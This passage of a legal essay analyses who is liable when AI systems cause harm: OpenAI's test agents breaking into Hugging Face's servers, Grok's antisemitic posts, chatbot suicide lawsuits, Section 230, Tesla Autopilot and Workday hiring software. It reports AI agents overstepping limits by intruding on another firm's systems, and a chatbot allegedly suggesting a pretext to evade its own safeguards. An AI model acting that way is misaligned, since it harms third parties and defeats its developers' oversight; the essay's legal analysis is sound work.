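But the defendant in a criminal case is a company or an engineer, not a program, and fear of prosecution can deter both from useful work. If careless testing counted as hacking, a university researcher could become a criminal because a supposedly isolated experiment reached a stranger's server. Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal for defamation and copyright. It is easier to accept there than in criminal law because a defendant usually stands to lose only money. A court also can't simply replace "knowingly" with "unreasonably" in a statute, so for hacking laws their essay is more useful to legislators than to LASST.

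### Treating the models' purpose as OpenAI's

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay would keep the requirement of intent and let courts find it in the system's behaviour. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a description of someone's state of mind. Courts routinely infer it or impute it to someone.

One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. When software makes a contract without human review, the decision to deploy it for that purpose supplies the intent.

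Gervais and Nay would therefore treat AI systems as agents that are not legal persons and attribute their conduct to the humans or companies behind them. Whether a court should call the conduct intentional would depend on a set of factors and on the legal purpose at stake. A court could then treat the agents' purpose in entering Hugging Face's systems as OpenAI's own. Describing the agents as autonomous would weaken OpenAI's defence, because the better it showed that they had planned the break-in themselves, the stronger the evidence would be of a purpose that the court could attribute to OpenAI.

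Gervais and Nay present Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states, so responsibility must always lead back to a human. This is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to programs. The two pairs differ more over how to apply a legal requirement such as "knowingly". Ayres and Balkin would accept unreasonable conduct by the developer in place of knowledge, while Gervais and Nay would ask whether the system behaved as if it knew.

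Their approach is weak because the familiar examples all include a human choice that covers the act. A firm that deploys software to make contracts has chosen to make contracts. When a court convicts a company, it usually relies on what human employees knew or intended. OpenAI chose to have its models attack the targets in a test, but nobody there is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Attributing the agents' purpose to OpenAI would mean punishing the company for a plan that no human had.

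It is also unclear which agents should count, because some saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. One wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Under employment law, an employer does not escape liability for a dishonest employee by pointing to the honest ones. The agents that went ahead were also pursuing a goal OpenAI had set them, so they resembled a salesman who cheats to meet his target more than the Morrisons auditor with his vendetta. This reasoning explains why an employer should pay for a wrong, but it does not show that the employer intended it, so Gervais and Nay's approach is more convincing as a basis for compensation than for a criminal conviction.

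### The Senate hearing and the Hawley-Murphy bill

The day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" with the break-in as its main example. The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had invited Altman, who declined to appear. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

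Hawley wanted AI companies to follow a simple rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices could already reach some of these incidents. He was less confident about criminal law, because legislators wrote the hacking statutes with human intent in mind. Ohm told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law." He urged Congress to consider liability without fault, known as strict liability, for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That proposal might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, since nobody was hurt and a website for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

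The White House had taken a softer approach the day before, announcing that AI executives had accepted in a signed document that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. When Hawley announced his plans, he said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that criminal hacking law covers AI companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

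Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. It is easier to prove than knowledge but harder than negligence. Under a recklessness rule, a claimant would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access to Hugging Face, only that someone recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. The decision to run the test without the usual protections would help the claimant, while OpenAI's efforts to validate the isolated environment would help its defence. Much would depend on whether the people who restarted the tests in July knew what their colleagues had seen in May.

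The criminal part may cover only those who deploy an agent to commit a crime, in which case it would not apply to a company whose agents broke into another firm during a test. The civil part, as Hawley described it, is milder than his slogan, because a customer who breaks a vase in a shop pays for it even if he was careful, while an AI developer would pay only if it had been reckless.

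## Chatbot output as protected speech: Grok, Character.AI and ChatGPT

When a system only produces words, its maker can also invoke the First Amendment, whereas nobody has argued that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was a form of expression. The amendment's protection covers private lawsuits too, because a judge who orders someone to pay damages for their words is using state power against speech.

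A company can invoke free-speech protection for a chatbot's output in two ways. It can claim the output as its own expression, as a newspaper would claim an editorial, or it can argue that users have a right to receive the output, whoever or whatever produced it. The second argument is more useful to a firm that also wants to avoid liability for the output, because the firm doesn't have to present the words as its own.

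### xAI in Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has since been renamed SpaceXAI, used both arguments against Colorado in April. The state's Senate Bill 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law used that term for unlawful differences in treatment or impact when AI plays a part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked a federal court to stop the state's attorney general from enforcing the law, which carried a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

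xAI based the argument about its own expression on how engineers build a language model. They choose the training data, collect good answers for the model to imitate, reward some responses and penalise others, and write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every query. xAI described these as value judgements. In its example, a model might name Denver's Nikola Jokić as the best basketball player because his name often appears near the word "basketball", but a developer from Oklahoma City could retrain it to prefer Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. The company also quoted Grok 4.1's system prompt, in which it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It concluded that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act, like designing a video game, and that Colorado was forcing it to speak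 the state's message.

xAI then argued on behalf of its users. It wrote that Grok's answers are speech, that users are entitled to receive them, and that it "makes no difference" that an AI system generated them. It relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailing foreign political propaganda into the country. The foreign authors had no First Amendment rights, but the American addressees did.

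Colorado could make a strong reply to at least part of this argument. Its law was about decisions, and xAI itself had described recruiters screening résumés with Grok and mortgage brokers using it in underwriting to show that the law applied to it. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. A résumé score is more like that sign than an editorial. xAI answered that the state was favouring a viewpoint, because the law exempted uses of AI that increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and that complying would mean retraining or constraining Grok itself.

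No judge has decided who is right. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the law was itself discriminatory. Three days later, at the parties' request, the court put the case on hold and barred the state from enforcing the law in the meantime. The legislature then replaced the law with a new version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the new version drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little to decide. xAI has to ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and had not done so by mid-November.

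The company has also sued Minnesota over a law against "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the speech argument was likely to succeed, and xAI has appealed.

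### The Hitler posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the apology later posted on Grok's account. The apology attributed Grok's posts to a software update, "independent of the underlying language model", that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

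Schneier includes this explanation in his list of evasions and points out that the apology appeared under Grok's name. The account name is weak evidence, because the apology uses "we" and refers to Grok in the third person, as something "we" had investigated and repaired.

xAI's explanation also led back to the company, because it blamed code and instructions that xAI had made instead of blaming the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's finding that the update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the lines that xAI held responsible. They included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

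So xAI did not describe Grok as autonomous in July 2025, and its explanation does not contradict its Colorado complaint. If anything, the explanation supports the complaint's account of system prompts as a place where developers put their values into a model. The instructions behind the Hitler posts served that purpose too, and the one about political correctness closely resembles the line that xAI later showed the court as an editorial judgement. That is awkward for the company, because if the later line expresses xAI's views, it is hard to see why the earlier one did not.

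xAI can reply that an accident is not a judgement, since it had retired the old instructions and nobody meant to restore them. But a newspaper that prints a discarded draft by mistake has still published it. The reply also weakens the complaint, in which xAI sought protection for choices that "embody deliberate judgment". By its own account, Grok spent 16 hours producing text that reflected no such judgement. A court that protected Grok's output as xAI's expression would need some way of telling which output expressed anything xAI had decided.

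Musk's own comments differ from the official account, which cleared the model. According to Engadget, he wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which shifts some of the blame to users. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was describing the general difficulty of keeping Grok away from political extremes, but the remark fits badly with the official account. xAI has since sued a man for misusing Grok to make images, although Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* found no evidence that he had hacked it.

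The July 2025 explanations were all social media posts. xAI made only the Colorado claims in court, and estoppel law determines whether those claims could bind the company in another case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida, along with Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

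Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on such lawsuits, quotes its two core arguments. The first was that the First Amendment bars claims over harmful speech, including claims that would restrict the public's right to receive it. The second, a fallback, was that even without the First Amendment, product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". Courthouse News reported that the company cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference".

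Neither argument relies on the chatbot having acted by itself. Garcia, however, based her argument on the nature of the chatbot. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that she argued speech requires an intention to convey a message, and that language models have no intentions in the human sense. She drew this partly from *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a flag-burning case. The company replied that its characters produce "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for an intended message.

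The company was right about that test, which courts use to decide whether conduct such as flag-burning is expressive. They treat a novel as speech without asking what the novelist meant. But a novel has a human author, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote what the chatbot told Garcia's son.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. Courthouse News reported that she had found language models not to be speech, but she decided less than that. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She also agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, a point missing from Schneier's summary that she accepted neither of the company's arguments. As the libertarian magazine Reason explains, however, the company first had to convince her that the output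 was protected speech, and she found that it had failed to say why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. (An LLM is a large language model.)

On the second argument, Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. A failure to check users' ages is clearly a defect in the app. Other alleged defects are harder to classify, because a flaw in a chatbot's design usually shows up in what the chatbot writes.

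The ruling has little weight as a precedent. Conway was one trial judge deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, and at that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called her treatment of the First Amendment a "punt". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope". No appeal court had ruled on the case when Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026, on confidential terms.

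### Raine v. OpenAI

On 25 November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer in a California state court to the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old whose case Schneier cites. A defendant may plead inconsistent defences in an answer, so OpenAI was free to plead the First Amendment alongside its "as is" terms and its claim that Raine evaded the safeguards.

OpenAI also said that Raine's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the filing, he told the chatbot that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

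The last of these points raises a better question about consistency than the speech defence does. OpenAI counts ChatGPT's good advice in its favour while denying responsibility for the replies the parents complain about. It can answer that the good advice reflects the product's design and that the harmful replies came only after Raine had got around that design. The parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext he used. If they can prove that, the workaround was part of how the product behaved, and OpenAI will find it hard to blame him for using it.

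A company can plead free speech and still offer its product "as is", because speakers are allowed to disclaim accuracy. Such disclaimers had already helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia judge threw out the radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit over ChatGPT's false statement that somebody had accused him of embezzlement. She ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the statement did not believe it. A warning about accuracy protects people from believing something false, but it does much less for a teenager whose parents say that a chatbot encouraged him to die, since their complaint is not mainly that he was misinformed.

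The Raine case appears to be still pending, and no court appears to have ruled on its First Amendment defence.

### The case for a listener's right

The companies' best argument is that people have a right to read chatbot output, whether or not a chatbot is a speaker. Conway herself acknowledged Justice Antonin Scalia's remark, in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers". Someone who finds a pamphlet in the street has a right to read it without knowing who wrote it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That danger is real, and a ban would harm readers just as much if no human had written the criticism.

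The precedents don't go quite that far. The propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, though they were abroad and had no First Amendment rights. The case shows that listeners can have a right to receive speech from a source that has no rights of its own, but it doesn't settle whether they can have a right to words that no person composed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that handing decisions about content to an AI system might weaken their connection to the people whose expression the Constitution protects.

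The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted in Garcia's case, offers a way around this difficulty. It attributes the expression to humans, both the developers who train and tune a model "to produce desired outputs" and the users who steer it with their prompts. This strengthens the case for calling the output speech, but it also makes the output harder for the developer to disown.

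Calling something speech also doesn't make its author immune from liability. A newspaper's reporting is protected speech, but the newspaper can still lose a defamation case. A company can therefore consistently defend its chatbot's output against censorship and accept liability when the chatbot defames someone. Schneier argues that no human speaker has the freedom AI companies want, citing a young woman whom Massachusetts convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. The case also supports a point in the companies' favour, that people can be held legally responsible for what they say.

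But Character Technologies asked for protection from negligence and product liability claims as well as from censorship. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims over harmful speech, even where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. On that view, a company might escape liability for a chatbot that talked a teenager into killing himself, though it would be liable for one that defamed him.

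The comparison with songs is the weakest part of this argument. Osbourne sang to the public and knew nothing about any particular listener, while the chatbot replied to one boy for months. The Massachusetts woman was also talking to one person, and the court could convict her because she had acted recklessly. A chatbot has no state of mind for a court to examine, and the company's employees took no part in the conversation. Applying the rule for songs to chatbots could therefore give their makers more freedom than a person has in a private conversation.

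A listener's right also has a limit, because it belongs to the users and the company is asserting it on their behalf. A court order requiring Character.AI to check ages, or to stop its characters from discussing suicide with children, would do little to restrict adults who want to read what the characters write.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. A service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, because it then counts as a provider too.

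An AI company that claims its chatbot's output as its own expression therefore gives up its best argument for Section 230. The listener's argument avoids this problem, because people can have a right to receive speech that came from somebody else. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. OpenAI pleaded both Section 230 and the First Amendment in its answer in Raine.

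OpenAI would have difficulty naming somebody else as the author of ChatGPT's replies, because Raine wrote only the prompts and millions of other people wrote only the training data. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm, expects developers to compare their systems to search engines and summarisation tools that draw on existing information, much as Google did with AI Overviews, according to its blog *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and sorting other people's content, and so falls outside the protection, but his remark has no legal force. Swift (2026) described the question as unsettled in January in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, and no federal appeal court appears to have answered it since.

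One case that could answer it is Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI, filed in New York in January over sexualised deepfakes of her that Grok had produced. She argues in her complaint, quoted by The Verge (2026), that material Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", and so not information from somebody else. Three months later xAI said something very similar in a complaint in Colorado. The company could reply that it claimed only its design choices as its own expression and defended the output on behalf of its users, but the Colorado complaint does not separate the two. In the introduction, xAI objected that forcing Grok's output to conform to the state's views would compel the company itself to speak.

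### Anderson v. TikTok and the courts that disagreed

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit made the trade-off explicit in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt, and she died trying to copy it. A lower court dismissed her mother's lawsuit because somebody else had made the video.

The appeal court revived much of the case by relying on *Moody*, which the Supreme Court had decided that summer. Social media companies in *Moody* had resisted regulation by arguing that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and the justices agreed. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 gave it no immunity for them.

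The court limited its reasoning to videos that TikTok had chosen to promote. It noted that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video through TikTok's search function, because TikTok would then have looked more like a store of other people's material. This passage would not help AI companies much if they tried to use it. A chatbot also responds to a user's request, but it writes a new answer instead of finding a video that somebody else made.

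*Anderson* binds the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and courts elsewhere have been reluctant to follow it. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeal court, ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, in a suit by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that deciding which posts to show people is part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects.

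The main objection to *Anderson* is that a recommendation can be TikTok's expression and still be a way of publishing somebody else's video. Editors have always expressed something by choosing what to print, and Congress passed Section 230 partly so that online services could make such choices without becoming liable for everything they carried. The objection is much weaker for chatbots, because the company isn't publishing somebody else's video.

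A New York appeal court went further in July 2025, when it dismissed claims against social media companies over the racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. By three votes to two, the judges rejected the reasoning in *Anderson* and added that the companies would have won even if it had been right. If the recommendations were other people's speech, Section 230 protected the companies, and if they were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment did. The majority called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" proposition. A chatbot company probably couldn't rely on Section 230, because its system wrote the words. It could still rely on the First Amendment, but only if it persuaded a court that words nobody composed are speech, which Character Technologies had failed to show Conway.

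## Tesla and Workday: advertised as autonomous, defended as a tool

When a Tesla crashes with its driver-assistance software on, the company argues that the driver was driving, but its advertising has often suggested otherwise. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

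Tesla's basic package, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving, a more expensive package, also handles turns and junctions. Engineers class both as Level 2 systems, which means the driver has to watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for the car.

Blaming the driver has often worked in court. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides v. Tesla* was harder for Tesla because the people hurt were bystanders.

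### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour when Autopilot's cruise control would have kept it to 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

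The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, set out the evidence and sent most of the case to a jury. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and keep using Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road.

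Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon alleged three design defects: Tesla had not confined Autopilot to suitable roads, had not properly checked that drivers were watching the road, and had not made the car brake for an obstacle like the Tahoe. They also alleged that the warnings were inadequate. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that this claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

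McGee admitted he knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that stopping was his job. But he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid hitting a parked car. Bloom held that McGee's carelessness did not rule out Tesla's liability, because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

### Advertising as evidence

Tesla tried to keep its promotional videos and the public statements of its chief executive, Elon Musk, away from the jury. McGee had testified that nothing Musk said influenced his decision to buy the car. In a second order, four days after the first, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury consider both the videos and the statements. Under one of Florida's two tests, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another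 way the manufacturer could foresee. An advertisement helps show what ordinary consumers expect, whether or not a particular driver saw it.

Under this reasoning, the jury could judge the car by what Tesla had told the public about it, and Bloom did not have to decide whether Tesla had contradicted itself. Tesla could still argue that the driver was in control, because evidence law lets claimants use a company's past statements against it without binding the company to them.

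The plaintiffs could win without proving that people thought the car could drive itself. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers thought so, and McGee did not think so either. He expected only that a car on Autopilot would not run into a large parked vehicle. Musk had encouraged that belief in 2016, when he said the radar would make the car brake for anything dense it was about to hit, even "an alien spaceship", and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on.

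Tesla replied that Musk's statements were mostly about the future, that he had never said its 2019 cars would brake for objects outside their lane, and that he had warned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs. This reply is convincing about the stop sign but less so about the Tahoe, because few buyers would have guessed that the promise applied only to obstacles in their own lane.

Bloom limited how the plaintiffs could use this evidence. She excluded statements clearly about the future or about fully self-driving cars, although Tesla (2025) complained in its motion for a new trial that the plaintiffs' lawyers had repeatedly ignored that ruling. She dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to Tesla, she also decided at the end of the evidence that Musk's statements could not justify punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them, so they had not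 caused the crash.

Buyers who sue over advertising have to show that people saw it. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed a class action over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), the claim was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024, and Lin accepted that buyers in general had been exposed to it. She did not accept that they had been exposed to a prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla has asked an appeal court to undo the class, arguing that there is no proof that every member saw the hardware claim.

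### The verdict, and Tesla's reply

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, 67% responsible. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

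During the trial, Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". In its motion for a new trial, Tesla argued that McGee had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said it had also warned him in the manual (which he never read), when he first enabled Autosteer, every time he switched it on, and with one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, adds that manufacturers should not have to warn people about obvious dangers such as driving without looking, and that verdicts like this one will discourage them from offering new safety features.

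Jurors heard several theories of what was wrong with the car and its warnings, and nobody can tell from the verdict which of them persuaded the jury, as Tesla itself says. So the case does not prove that the advertising outweighed the warnings.

Tesla's reply is weakest where the company could have enforced its own warnings. It told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways but did not stop them using it elsewhere, although the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not work on unsuitable roads. Tesla also recorded McGee's strikeouts and let him continue. It argues that no car in 2019 had all the safeguards the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. One of those experts conceded the point about the phone. But if Autopilot had not worked on Card Sound Road, it would at least not have given him a reason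 to think he could look away. After reviewing other Autopilot crashes, the federal road-safety regulator concluded that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control".

Other courts have given Tesla's warnings more weight. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, noting that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse". In December 2025 a federal appeal court rejected a lawsuit by investors who said Musk had exaggerated what the technology could do. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges pointed out that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". They took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it.

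These rulings are consistent with *Benavides* because the legal questions differed. The investors had to show that Tesla had misled them, and a warning is a good defense against that claim. A bystander in Florida has to show that the car was less safe than people would expect, and one sentence in a manual may do little to change that expectation.

The punitive award is even weaker evidence about advertising. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought the jury was punishing Tesla for covering up data. Tesla denies any cover-up, but Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

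In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it in July. One of their arguments is that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would not affect the punitive award if the court counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but the attorneys general want it to count only Tesla's share, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

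### California's case over the names

The *Benavides* jury could order Tesla to pay damages, but it had no power to change the company's product names. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, could threaten Tesla's right to sell cars in the state. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with statements such as a promise of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

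Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise the car and that the DMV had known about the names for years. It also argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising, including names that suggest autonomy, while telling other courts that its drivers were in control. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can defend its right to use a name without claiming that the name is literally accurate. But Tesla can't easily argue that everybody knows a driver must supervise the car while fighting to keep a name that suggests otherwise.

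In December 2025 an administrative judge found that Tesla had misled consumers and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding.

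Tesla's disclaimers did not let it keep the names, although the DMV took more than three years to get them changed. Britain has chosen to restrict such claims by statute before a car goes on sale, but neither approach compensates people who have already been hurt.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that companies use to hire and manage employees. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday to screen applicants and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

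Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. This could have ended the case, because the federal laws Mobley relied on apply mainly to employers and employment agencies. In July 2024 Lin, the judge in the Tesla buyers' case, agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since it did not find workers for its customers. But the same laws also treat an employer's agent as an employer, and she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent.

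Lin reasoned that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's software did more than carry out employers' instructions, and Lin described it as "participating in the decision-making process". The supplier of a spreadsheet or an email program would not be an agent, because those programs only carry out the employer's instructions. She warned that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could gut discrimination law.

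The agent in this ruling is Workday itself, and a company can be an agent even if DeMott is right that software cannot. Mobley also uses agency for an unusual purpose, so that the agent itself can be held liable, though the employers could still be liable too. In a case like Moffatt's, a claimant would call the chatbot an agent to hold the airline liable.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Mobley does not have to prove what anyone at Workday intended, so he avoids the problem LASST faces with "knowingly" in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

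California's ban on the autonomy defence would not have made much difference to Workday or Tesla, because neither company raised that defence. Tesla blamed a driver, Workday pointed to employers, and both played down how much their software did. The claimants were the ones who stressed the software's role. Mobley needs to show that Workday's tools are more than a spreadsheet, and his case becomes stronger the more they decide without an employer's involvement. A defect test that takes account of public expectations helped the claimants against Tesla, and a broad definition of "employer" helped Mobley against Workday.

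In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged forty and over can join if Workday's software denied them a recommendation. Workday objected that its customers used the software in too many different ways for applicants to sue together. Lin replied that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's AI recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period covered. In July 2025 Lin extended the case to applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI hiring product Workday had bought the year before.

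None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated against anyone. In July 2024 Lin had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, and the threshold for preliminary approval is low. No court appears to have decided the main question yet.

### Workday's other workforce

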